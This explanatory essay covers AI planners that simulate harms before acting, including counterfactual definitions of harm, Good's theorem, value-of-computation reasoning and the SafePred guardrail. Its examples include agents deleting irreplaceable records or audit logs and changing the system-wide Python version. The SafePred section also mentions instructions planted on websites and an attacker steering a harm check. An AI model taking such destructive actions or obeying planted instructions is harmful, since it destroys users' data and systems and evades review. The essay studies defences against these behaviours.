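# Simulating possible harms before acting: what it gains an AI planner and what it costs

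## Planning by simulation, and what counts as a harm

An AI system that plans by simulation uses a model of its surroundings to predict what would follow from each action open to it, then compares the predictions before choosing what to do. Chess and Go programs work this way, and so do some robots and self-driving cars. More recently the method has spread to software agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, browsing the web or sending email. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recounts that Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943, before AI was a field, that organisms survive by holding working models of the world in their minds and trying out actions there first.

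A system that can predict the benefits of its actions can also predict their harms. The roboticist Alan Winfield outlined a design for this in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013): a robot generates its possible next actions, tests each in an internal model, and blocks those that turn out to be unsafe. This is appealing because a mistake in the model wastes some computing time, while the same mistake in the world may do much more harm.

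For example, an agent might have to free space on a company's server and find a large folder that looks like an old backup. Deleting the folder immediately is worth 10 units of value to the company. But there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the folder holds the only copy of some records, in which case deleting it causes a loss of 20,000 units. The agent could instead archive the folder to cheaper storage, which is worth only 6 units because it is slower, but destroys nothing.

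| | Another copy exists (999 in 1,000) | Only copy (1 in 1,000) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | 10 − 20,000 = −19,990 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Archive first | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Archiving is better by 16 on average, even though deleting gives the better result 999 times out of 1,000.

### States, chance and rollouts

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a decision process. The world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the action and chance together determine the next state. Each step also brings a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that train agents by reward, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

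Agents rarely see the whole state, which is why Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy over the history of what the agent has observed and done. On the server, the state includes whether a second copy of the records exists, but the agent sees only file names and dates. It may learn nothing more after deleting a file. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses file deletion as its example of an action that can change the state without producing informative output. An agent that has destroyed the records could therefore see the same screen as one that has removed a spare copy.

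A world model is whatever a planner uses to predict what follows from an action. Zhu notes that the term has no settled meaning and that people apply it to physics-style simulators, video generators and much else. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* describes a set-up in which a language model serves as the world model. It receives a description of the environment, the history so far and a proposed action, and predicts the observation that would result. The Shanghai team defines a world model as something that compresses the workings of the physical world with finite computing resources, which means it always leaves something out.

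Running the world model forward produces a rollout, one imagined sequence of actions and outcomes. Murphy's pseudo-code starts from a state, lets the policy pick an action, has the model return the next state and a reward, adds these to a list, and repeats for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. On the server, a three-step rollout might consist of deleting the folder, checking the free space, and reporting the job done. This rollout ends well before March, when an auditor asks for the records.

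Because chance enters at every step, two rollouts of the same action can end differently. In *DESPOT*, a planning method for agents that see only part of the state, Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) define a scenario as a starting state, drawn from what the agent believes, followed by a list of random numbers. Given a scenario and a sequence of actions, the simulator produces exactly one trajectory. A planner can therefore test every plan on the same scenarios, so that no plan looks good merely because it had better luck. In the table above, the two middle columns are scenarios, and each cell under them gives the result of one rollout.

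### The planning loop

With these parts, a planner can run a loop. It proposes actions, simulates each one, scores the predicted outcomes, takes the action with the best score, observes the result, and starts again. Murphy calls this decision-time planning.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a planner that checks for harm before acting. It simulates each candidate action for a set number of steps, assuming the agent takes the action at the first step and does nothing afterwards. It discards any candidate whose predicted path breaks a safety condition at any step, then picks the one that best serves the goal from the rest. If none remain, the agent defers. For agents built on language models, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes two uses of a world model: producing candidate futures from which the agent chooses, and checking an action the agent has already proposed. Both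 require a choice of how far ahead to look. Looking only a few steps ahead takes little compute but can miss later harms, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with depth.

An agent that repeats the loop can do better than one that plans once and carries the plan out, because it can use what it observes along the way. Murphy illustrates this with a two-step example. Going down at the first step gives a reward of 20 whatever comes next. Going up leads, with equal chance, to one of two places. The right second move is up in one place and down in the other; the right move gives 30 and the wrong one gives nothing. A planner that must fix both moves in advance expects only 15 from going up, so it goes down and gets 20. A planner that can see where it is after its first move goes up and gets 30 every time.

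Reassessing the plan after the first step helps only when that step leaves something to decide. Reassessing can't restore a deleted folder, which is a large part of the reason for checking such actions beforehand.

An agent can also use the same world model ahead of time. In what Murphy calls background planning, the agent generates imaginary experience and uses it to train a policy, which then chooses actions without searching. Murphy compares this with planning at the moment of decision mainly on speed and flexibility. Planning at the moment of decision is much slower, but it can handle a new goal or a changed constraint without retraining.

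### Prediction and counterfactuals

Before acting, the agent can ask what will happen if it deletes the folder. This question differs in more than tense from asking, after the records have vanished, whether they would still exist had the agent archived the folder first.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns what we can infer from an observation, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Intervention concerns what an action will do, such as whether taking aspirin will stop my headache. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened otherwise in a past case, such as whether my headache would have stopped without the aspirin. We cannot answer a question at one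 level using only information from a lower level. Even a controlled trial cannot show what would have happened to the patients who received the drug if they had not, because nobody can rerun their treatment without it. Courts ask a counterfactual question when they consider whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action.

Pearl's method for computing a strict counterfactual is to infer the hidden circumstances from what happened (abduction), change what was done (action), and predict the result with those circumstances held fixed (prediction). In the server example, the chance that the folder held the only copy was 1 in 1,000 before the deletion, but the loss of the records makes it certain. Holding that fact fixed and switching to archiving gives 6 instead of −19,990, so the deletion made the outcome worse by 19,996. The earlier forecast of a difference of 16 was also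 correct, because it was based on the 1 in 1,000 chance.

A model can make perfect forecasts and still get the counterfactuals wrong. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, gives an example in which a hidden disturbance moves an object. In one model, the disturbance pushes the object the same way whichever of two actions the robot takes, so switching actions would have changed nothing. In the other model, it pushes the object one way under one action and the opposite way under the other. Each action on its own produces the same bell curve of results in both models, so trying the actions one at a time will never reveal which model is right, however many trials are run.

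Engineers use the word "counterfactual" both for what might happen and for what might have happened. In *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, Hart and Knoll (2020) describe a system that simulates the next second several times before letting a learned policy steer a car onto a motorway, with each nearby car in turn braking, holding its speed or accelerating. They call these simulations counterfactual worlds. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses the same word for simulations run after a human operator takes over one of Waymo's self-driving cars. The company simulates what might have happened in the next few seconds if the operator had not intervened.

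The loose usage can mislead. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) considers a recorded drive in which a red car emerges from a side street, and asks what the camera would have seen had the driver accelerated. The red car would still have emerged. But the usual method gives the world model only the new action and the footage from before the car appeared, so the model can return a plausible video with no red car in it. In a simulator that could replay the same traffic under different actions, two representative driving models failed to match what happened when the action changed.

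An agent that simulates harms before acting is making predictions, in Pearl's terms, even if a paper calls them counterfactuals. Predictions are enough to choose the action with the best average result. Scenarios bring predictions close to counterfactuals, though, because trying two actions under one scenario compares their results in the same world. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) use this in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* to learn from past experience. In their example, Alice took one of two job offers and regrets it. She can use what she now knows to infer what the two companies were really like, then ask how the other job would have gone, without having to imagine companies from scratch.

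### What counts as a harm

Defining harm requires a return to strict counterfactuals. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so a planner that only counts survivors would rate them equally. Doctors can tell them apart because the first treatment kills nobody, while 10 of every 100 patients given the second die when they would have lived without treatment.

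Richens and colleagues turn this into a measure by comparing an action with a default. The harm is the expected shortfall in the cases where the default would have gone better, and the benefit is the expected gain in the remaining cases. Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average value between the action and the default. If the default is leaving the folder alone, worth 0, then deleting has an expected benefit of 9.99 and an expected harm of 19.99, which gives the −10 in the table. A harm-averse agent puts extra weight on the 19.99.

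Calculating this measure requires knowledge of causal structure, which ordinary outcome statistics do not supply, and the result depends on the default. Most planning research uses a simpler method, in which a designer lists the bad outcomes, such as a collision or a lost file, and the planner checks for them. This works just as well in the server example, because the records are safe unless the agent deletes them. It would work much less well in medicine, where patients also die untreated, because listing death as a bad outcome does not separate deaths caused by treatment from those that would have happened anyway.

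Once the designer has a list of harms, the planner needs a way to score them. The most common method by far, according to *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), is to give each outcome a score and take the average. Harm then trades against benefit at a fixed rate. Deleting scores −10 and loses to the alternative, which scores 6. It would win only if the chance of destroying the only copy were below 1 in 5,000. But someone has to choose the penalty for destroying the only copy, here 20,000, and that choice is the method's weak point. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) cites earlier work showing that the penalty that gives the desired balance may be unclear or may not exist. When only a few plans are available, a small rise in the penalty can switch the planner from an overly risky plan to an overly cautious one, and no penalty produces a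 choice in between.

Another approach limits the probability of harm. In *ConstrainedZero* (2024), the designer specifies which events count as failures and how likely a failure may be, and the planner seeks the most reward within that limit. Aviation and finance often state their requirements this way. Hart and Knoll's merging car follows a similar rule and switches to a plain lane-following program if too many of the simulated worlds end in a collision. A limit of 1 in 10,000 forbids deleting the folder, but a limit of 1 in 100 permits it. If the scoring doesn't count the loss of 20,000 anywhere else, the planner then deletes the folder because 10 is more than 6, and the size of the loss has no effect on the decision. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) points out that limiting the average cost instead cannot guarantee a strict limit on the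 probability of failure.

The planner can instead judge each action by its worst case. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as maximising reward under the worst conditions within an assumed range of uncertainty. Deleting the folder then scores −19,990 and archiving it scores 6, so the planner would refuse to delete even if the chance of the worst case were 1 in a billion. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) warns that this can produce overly pessimistic policies. A compromise, which banking regulators adopted in 2014, is to average over some fraction of the worst cases. Averaged over the worst 1% of cases, deleting the folder scores −1,990.

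At the odds in the example, averaging and planning for the worst case both favour archiving, as does any limit stricter than 1 in 1,000. If the chance of deleting the only copy were ten times lower, deleting would be worth 8 on average, so an averaging planner would delete, but a worst-case planner would still archive.

### Three views

Views differ on how much an agent should simulate before acting. One view is that it should simulate the harms of each action first, because some losses are permanent and a rollout takes little compute by comparison. Another is that it should simulate only while the value of computation is positive, meaning that the expected improvement in the decision from one more piece of reasoning outweighs the time and compute used. A third is that caution should be built in beforehand, either by training a policy that rarely does harm or by adding a shield, a component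 that blocks or replaces actions that a fixed rule or model classifies as unsafe. A shield could prevent the agent on the server from deleting anything it has not archived. Much of the disagreement is about facts. If the odds of harm are 1 in 1,000, nearly every rollout of the deletion looks fine, so it matters how many rollouts a planner needs to detect the danger and which scenarios it can safely skip. It also matters how far ahead a world model's predictions can be trusted, and whether an agent that imagines more harms ends up doing nothing. Another question is whether current language-model agents behave more safely when something forecasts the consequences of their actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that they do not always do so.

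## The case for simulating harms before each action

Learning only from its own mistakes is a poor way for an agent to learn about rare, permanent harms, because it has to cause them first. Suppose the agent on the server simulates nothing. It deletes every folder that looks like an old backup and records the results. There is a 90% chance that its first 100 deletions destroy nothing of value. If so, it has gained 10 units per deletion, against 6 for archiving, so it keeps deleting. When it eventually deletes the only copy of some records, it learns from the mistake, but the records are permanently lost. The company loses 20,000 units, five times what deleting gains over archiving in 1,000 harmless cases.

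It might not learn even then, because the loss comes to light when the auditor asks for the records in March, and by then nobody may connect it with the deletion. Some actions also destroy the evidence of the harm they do. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a safety check for agents that operate computers, gives the example of an agent that cleans up log files. Nothing looks wrong at the time, but later audits have nothing to trace. To avoid such a mistake without having made it before, an agent needs a warning from some source other than its own experience.

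A world model can warn of a harm if it has learned from other people's losses. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model trained on web text draws on broader experience than any one person has. Such a model may also be able to predict a harm that nobody has described in quite the same form by combining facts, such as that auditors ask for old records and that deleted files are hard to recover. It will still miss harms that have left no trace in its training data.

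Developers could use the same knowledge to build caution into the agent in advance. So when an action can't be undone, the warning has to come before it, but the agent doesn't necessarily have to run a simulation at that moment. Simulating then does let the agent use details of the case that a general rule can't anticipate. For example, someone writing a rule about backups can't know that a particular folder's name appears in an email about next month's audit.

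### Good's theorem

A more general argument for simulation comes from decision theory. In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good considered an agent that can make an observation before choosing an action, without using time or other resources. The agent is an ideal Bayesian, which means it assigns a probability to every possibility, revises these probabilities correctly when it learns something, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Good proved that making the observation never lowers the agent's expected utility.

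Others had reached similar results before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If we are betting on a horse, we can calculate its chance of winning from its jockey's name alone or from everything we know. Both calculations may be correct, so why should we prefer the second?

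The server example illustrates the proof. Suppose the agent can run a free search that always reveals whether another copy of the records exists. The table splits each action's average value by what the search will find. Deleting contributes 999/1,000 × 10 = 9.99 in the first column and 1/1,000 × −19,990 = −19.99 in the second.

| | Search finds another copy | Search finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
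| Delete at once | 9.99 | −19.99 | −10 |
| Archive first | 5.994 | 0.006 | 6 |
| Best in each column | 9.99 | 0.006 | 9.996 |

Without the search, the agent must choose one row for both columns, and the better row gives 6. With the search, it can choose the best entry in each column and get 9.996, so the search is worth 3.996. The value of the search can't be negative, because each entry in the bottom row is at least as large as the entries above it.

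The general proof, which Torsell sets out in full, has the same form. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of action j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of the observation. By the rules of probability, P(Eₖ) × P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) equals P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), so the table entry for action j and result k is

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

An agent that looks before acting gets the sum of each column's largest entry, Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). This is never smaller than the largest row total, maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k), which is what the agent gets if it acts immediately.

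The two are equal if the same action is best no matter what the observation shows. Suppose the agent could learn only the folder's age, and that this would change the chance that the folder holds an only copy to either 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000. Deleting is better only when the chance is below 1 in 5,000, so the agent would archive in both cases and the information would have no value.

To apply the theorem to simulation, we have to treat a rollout as an observation, though strictly it isn't one. A rollout computes what the planner's world model already implies, which an ideal Bayesian agent would know without running anything, and it gives no new information about the server. Good faced a similar objection, because Ayer's puzzle concerned evidence that people already have. He replied that we can treat existing evidence as a record, and consulting the record as an observation. A real planner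 doesn't know everything its world model implies, so running the model is much like consulting a record. If rollouts took no time or compute and the planner interpreted them correctly, it would never have reason to refuse one.

Real rollouts take time and computation. Good's conclusion held only "provided that the cost is negligible", so a planner that uses real rollouts has to consider the value of computation.

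A real planner can also misinterpret its rollouts if it doesn't know how unreliable its simulator is. Suppose the world model always predicts that another copy exists, and the agent believes it. The agent then deletes the folder, which is worth −10 on average, when it would otherwise have archived it for 6, so the prediction lowers its expected utility by 16. Uncertain evidence alone would not cause this loss. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to agents that learn from such evidence, and showed that free evidence still never lowers their expected utility.

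Good also assumed that looking leaves the value of each action unchanged. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. They would enjoy the novel more, but only if they don't find out first who the villain is, so they are right to refuse a free plot summary. For a planner, the usual problem is delay, because a car that pauses to simulate a merge may lose the gap. In another of the essay's examples, a predictor fills two boxes with money according to whether it predicts that you will look out of the window before choosing, and you do worse if you look. Similarly, an attacker who knows that an agent checks for harm may be able to influence what the check finds.

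### Harm and the limits of scoring outcomes

Good's agent only maximizes expected utility. If we also want an agent to avoid causing harm, we have another reason to simulate, because ordinary outcome data may not show which actions are harmful.

Richens and colleagues, whose measure compares an action with a default, define the harm done by action a when it leads to outcome y as

h(a, y) = Σ P(the default would have led to y* | a, y) × max{0, U(default, y*) − U(a, y)}

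The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced in the same circumstances. Taking the maximum with zero prevents cases in which the default would have gone worse from cancelling the harm. To choose an action, the agent averages h over the outcomes it expects, multiplies the result by a number λ that represents its aversion to harm, and subtracts the product from the expected utility.

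Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is high enough. It treats the market's ups and downs as though it had caused them. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the clever trade, which leaves Alice better off in every case.

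Richens and colleagues then prove that no objective of the usual kind can be relied on to avoid needless harm. The exact result depends on four definitions:

- A factual objective is the average of any score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Expected utility, ordinary reward and learned models of human ratings are all factual objectives.
- An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.
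- The user's utility is outcome dependent for a set of actions if, for any two of them, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other.
- An outcome shift changes how outcomes follow from the situation and the action, and changes nothing else.

Suppose that in some situation the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two others. Then for every factual objective there is an outcome shift after which some policy that maximises the objective is strictly harmful, even if the agent is retrained after the shift. If the objective is the user's own expected utility, the default and one other action are enough. By contrast, subtracting λ times the harm from the user's utility never makes a strictly harmful action optimal, for any λ above zero, in any environment. The proofs cover one agent taking one action, and assume that no hidden factor influences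 both the action and the outcome.

The treatment example from the previous section shows why this happens. Half of all patients recover untreated, and the second treatment kills the 20% who are allergic to it. If the allergy is unrelated to whether patients would recover untreated, half of those it kills would have lived, and the expected harm is 0.1. If only patients who would have recovered are allergic, the harm is 0.2. If only patients who would have died are allergic, the harm is zero. The survival rates are the same in all three cases. The proof constructs environments like these, in which two actions have equal expected utility and every outcome statistic stays the same, but the more harmful action differs between environments. A factual objective ranks the two actions the same way in every environment, so it must allow the more harmful one in at least one of them.

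The theorem shows that a bad shift exists, but not how often one would occur. The proof also restricts the agent to the two non-default actions, one of them sometimes mixed with the default. The proof needs some such restriction because an agent rewarded only for taking the default would cause no harm by this measure in any environment, even without reasoning about counterfactuals, though it would do nothing useful beyond what the default already did.

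Richens and colleagues point out that a planner can measure counterfactuals directly in a simulator, because the chance events in it are known. The planner can run an action and the default under the same scenario, record any amount by which the action does worse, and repeat for other scenarios. A planner that only scores each action's predicted outcomes is still using a factual objective, so it doesn't get this benefit. The accuracy of the measured harm also depends on the simulator's causal structure.

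If the planner doesn't know the structure, it can still calculate an upper limit on the chance that an action kills someone who would otherwise have lived. That chance can't exceed either the chance of dying under the action or the chance of surviving under the default. The limit is 0.2 for both treatments. Using it is safe, but it makes the harmless treatment look as dangerous as the other.

Taking harm into account can make a practical difference. Richens and colleagues used a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%.

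### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that comparing an action with a default gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same damage. Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of the records in the afternoon, and an automatic clean-up would have deleted it that night. The records would be gone even if the agent had left the folder alone, so the comparison shows no harm, though most of us would say that the agent destroyed them. A more serious example in the paper is a military drone that bombs a refugee camp when a rebel group was about to kill the people living there.

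On their definition, an event harms someone if it meets two conditions. The outcome must be worse for the person than a default level of utility, which represents what they could reasonably expect. The event, rather than some alternative, must also have caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, we may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. The clean-up did not delete the records. If we hold that fixed and imagine that the agent left the folder alone, the records survive, so the agent caused the loss.

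The default level also separates harming people from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides against giving Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he might have been. But Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so Batman has not harmed him. If Batman had given him a set every year, not giving him one this year might count as harm.

Harm is strict if it also meets a third condition, that the outcome is no better than what would really have happened under the alternative. The paper's example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. Its passenger, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less than hitting the other car would have. The car has harmed Bob, but if its only other option was to carry on, it has not strictly harmed him. Bob objects that it should have alerted him, because he could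 have avoided both collisions. If we add this option and accept his claim, the harm is strict. The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives the model includes. This dependence is also a problem for a planner that considers only a few actions.

Beckers and colleagues also criticise the use of a default action. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, then a doctor who follows them does no harm by definition, even if the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues respond that the default is only a baseline, and that here the baseline should be no treatment. In cases like the clean-up, they measure harm along selected causal paths, leaving out the action's effect on what others do. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom to choose the paths that produce the desired answer.

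Richens and colleagues give their own counterexamples. In one, a soldier is drowning. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the causal definition counts the officer's inaction as harm, even though nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier. Richens and colleagues also note that the companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) assigns some harm to the first treatment, because some of the patients who die on it would have survived on the second.

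The definitions also differ in how much computation they need. Richens's basic measure needs one comparison run per scenario. The causal definition may require the planner to try every alternative action while holding each possible set of facts fixed. Beckers and colleagues accept that this is intractable in general, but expect models used to judge harm to be small. Richens and colleagues reply that even their drug example has a continuous range of doses. For a planner that has to check every action, Richens's measure seems the better starting point, with extra runs where something else might cause the same damage.

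### SafePred, a working system

SafePred, a predictive guardrail built by Chen and colleagues, checks each action of a computer-using agent before the agent carries it out. It forecasts the consequences of a proposed action and can send the action back for revision. Chen and colleagues contrast it with reactive guardrails, which assess an action by the current situation alone.

Their main example is an agent setting up a Python project that needs a different version of Python from the one installed on the computer. The safe solution is to create a virtual environment, a separate installation for the project, but the instructions don't mention one. The agent proposes to change the version for the whole system. This would get the project running, so a reactive guardrail would probably approve it. But package managers and other important services depend on the old version, and repairing them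 may require reinstalling the operating system.

Before the task begins, a language model converts written safety documents into a list of rules and merges the duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that actions must serve the goal of the task. It then handles each step as follows:

1. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions, such as changing the system's Python version.
2. A second language model, acting as the world model, receives the candidate along with the current screen contents, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and its recent steps.
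3. The world model predicts the immediate effect on the screen. Here the new version installs correctly.
4. It also predicts the long-term effect in words: whether the action advances the task, creates obstacles, or does something irreversible. Here it should predict that other services will break.
5. It compares both predictions with the rules, lists any that the action would violate, and explains why. A fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
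6. If any candidate scores at or below a threshold, the agent chooses among those candidates and acts.
7. If none does, the world model explains the risk and suggests alternatives. The agent revises its plan and proposes new candidates, perhaps including a virtual environment.

This repeats up to a maximum number of attempts. The published algorithm doesn't specify what the agent should do when the attempts run out.

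SafePred checks predictions against written rules and doesn't compare them with a default action, so it doesn't measure counterfactual harm. Its judgments therefore depend heavily on the rules. Chen and colleagues found that its main failures came from treating on-screen signs of an attack as general warnings, without assessing whether they posed a real risk. They attribute this partly to unclear rules.

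In Chen and colleagues' method, the long-term prediction is a single verbal judgment of what the present action might lead to, given the rules. They consider this more reliable than simulating a long series of screens, because errors build up from step to step and the predicted screens drift away from the real ones. The surroundings can also change at any point, for instance if an attacker plants a malicious instruction on a page the agent hasn't opened yet, and a simulation of a limited number of steps can't cover every such possibility.

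Sun and colleagues take the opposite approach for models that give advice. Their system predicts events that might follow from a piece of advice, then events that might follow from those, and rates each for likelihood and severity. It stops at a set depth or when all the new events are unlikely. It then predicts how the most important events would affect different groups of people and revises the advice. On 100 prompts about indirect harms, the method improved results by over 20%. The approaches may differ because the tasks differ. Someone giving advice on economic policy needs to know which broad consequences are plausible, but doesn't need to predict the exact state of a screen ten steps later.

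Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two sets of tasks. OS-Harm covers ordinary desktop programs and includes both malicious instructions planted by attackers and the agent's own mistakes. WASP covers planted instructions on websites. The agent was GPT-4o in every test. They compared SafePred with a general safety prompt, a prompt containing the safety rules, and HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also gives the agent feedback. SafePred and HarmonyGuard both used the language model Qwen3-Max.

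| | OS-Harm: followed rules | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed rules | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure. The two prompts made the agent safer but less successful, while SafePred made it both safer and more successful, probably because its guidance covers what to do as well as what to avoid.

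The evidence that SafePred foresees delayed harms is weaker. Chen and colleagues treat every WASP attack as a short-term risk, and only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve long-term ones. On those 44, the agent followed the rules 93.2% of the time without a guardrail and 100% of the time with SafePred, a difference of three tasks. With the general safety prompt, the agent also followed the rules 100% of the time but completed only one task. The paper reports a 35.0% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, which is impossible with 44 tasks; its other figures imply 11 completed tasks, or 25%, against 10 without a guardrail. When the researchers removed the long-term prediction, the results were about the same as with no guardrail. This suggests that the long-term prediction matters, but different results on a few tasks would change that conclusion.

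The quality of the world model matters too. With one of the weaker models, the agent completed only 19% of the OS-Harm tasks, fewer than with no guardrail. Chen and colleagues explain that such models often misclassify reasonable exploration as serious risk. Even with a strong model, checking every step takes more computation and time. On OS-Harm, SafePred raised the average number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) from about 133,000 to 248,000 per task, and tasks took about three times as long. HarmonyGuard was just as slow but used only about 159,000 tokens.

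## The case for simulating only while it pays

SafePred forecasts the consequences of every action, whether the agent is about to change the system's Python version or scroll down a page. Scrolling rarely harms anything, so nearly all the computation used to check it is wasted. The agent could instead treat each simulation as an action in its own right. Simulating takes time and compute, so the agent should do it only when the expected improvement in its decision is large enough to justify them. Researchers call this approach rational metareasoning, where metareasoning means reasoning about how to reason.

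People seem to ration their thinking in a similar way. Callaway, Gul and colleagues point out in *Learning to select computations* (2017) that the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second when it beat Garry Kasparov, who played almost as well while evaluating about three per second.

Hay, Russell and colleagues trace the approach to the 1960s in *Selecting Computations* (2012). In 1966 Howard worked out what a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. Matheson applied the same reasoning to computations in 1968. That year Good, whose theorem about free evidence had appeared a year earlier, independently proposed using it to control search in chess. In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied it to systems that have to act before they can finish their analysis. His *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*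 proposed weighing the benefit of more computation against the disadvantages of acting on a partial result. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the general theory, notably in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent has beliefs b and is considering a computation c, such as a simulation. If it acts now, it takes the action that looks best given b. If it runs c first, its beliefs change to some b′, and a different action may look best. The value of the computation is the expected improvement, minus the cost:

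VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) ] − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

The first term is an average over all the beliefs b′ that the computation might produce.

In the server example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the server holds an only copy. A perfect check raises the expected value from 6 to 9.996, so the agent should run the check if it uses resources worth less than the 3.996 gain.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose the check never raises a false alarm, but sometimes misses an only copy because it mistakes an unrelated file with the same name for a second copy. If it misses 10% of only copies, then in 1 case in 10,000 the agent will get an all-clear, delete the folder and destroy the records. The expected value is

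0.999 × 10 + 0.0001 × (−19,990) + 0.0009 × 6 = 7.996

so the check is worth about 2.0 before its cost. If it misses 20% of only copies, it is worth nothing.

| Check | Chance of an only copy after an all-clear | Best action after an all-clear | Expected value | Value of the check before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6 | – |
| Perfect | 0 | Delete | 9.996 | 3.996 |
| Misses 10% | 1 in 9,991 | Delete | 7.996 | 1.996 |
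| Misses 20% | 1 in 4,996 | Archive | 6 | 0 |

A simulation has value only if it can change the agent's choice, and the check that misses 20% of only copies can't. An all-clear cuts the chance that the folder is an only copy to about a fifth of what it was, or 1 in 4,996. Deleting is better only when that chance is below 1 in 5,000, so the agent will archive the folder whatever the check finds and may as well skip the check.

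The check is valuable here because it saves time. In 999 cases out of 1,000, it lets the agent delete the folder immediately and earn 10 instead of 6. Without the check, the agent would have archived the folder, so the records were never in danger. A perfect check would therefore still be worth 3.996 if the loss were 200,000 instead of 20,000. However, the larger loss would require a more accurate check, since one that missed more than about 2% of only copies would be useless. Aversion to harm also raises the accuracy required. If the agent subtracts the expected harm from its utility a second time, using the measure that Richens and colleagues propose, even the check that misses 10% is no longer good enough to act on.

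The check prevents losses when the agent would otherwise delete the folder. If the chance that the folder held the only copy of something were 1 in 10,000, deleting it would be worth 8 on average, and a perfect check would add about 2.0. At 1 in a million, the check would add only 0.02. A perfect check is worth most when the chance is close to 1 in 5,000, because the agent's two options are then about equally good on average.

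The amount of information a check provides is a poor guide to its value. Suppose the folder is equally likely to belong to the sales or the finance department, and the agent should do the same thing either way. Finding out which department owns it provides one bit of information and is worth nothing. Finding out whether the folder holds an only copy provides only about 0.01 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no, but is worth 3.996. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that a planner that always chooses the most informative computation can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the value available. But if the possible losses are bounded, a computation that provides very little information about what matters to the decision can't be worth much on its own.

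### When to stop

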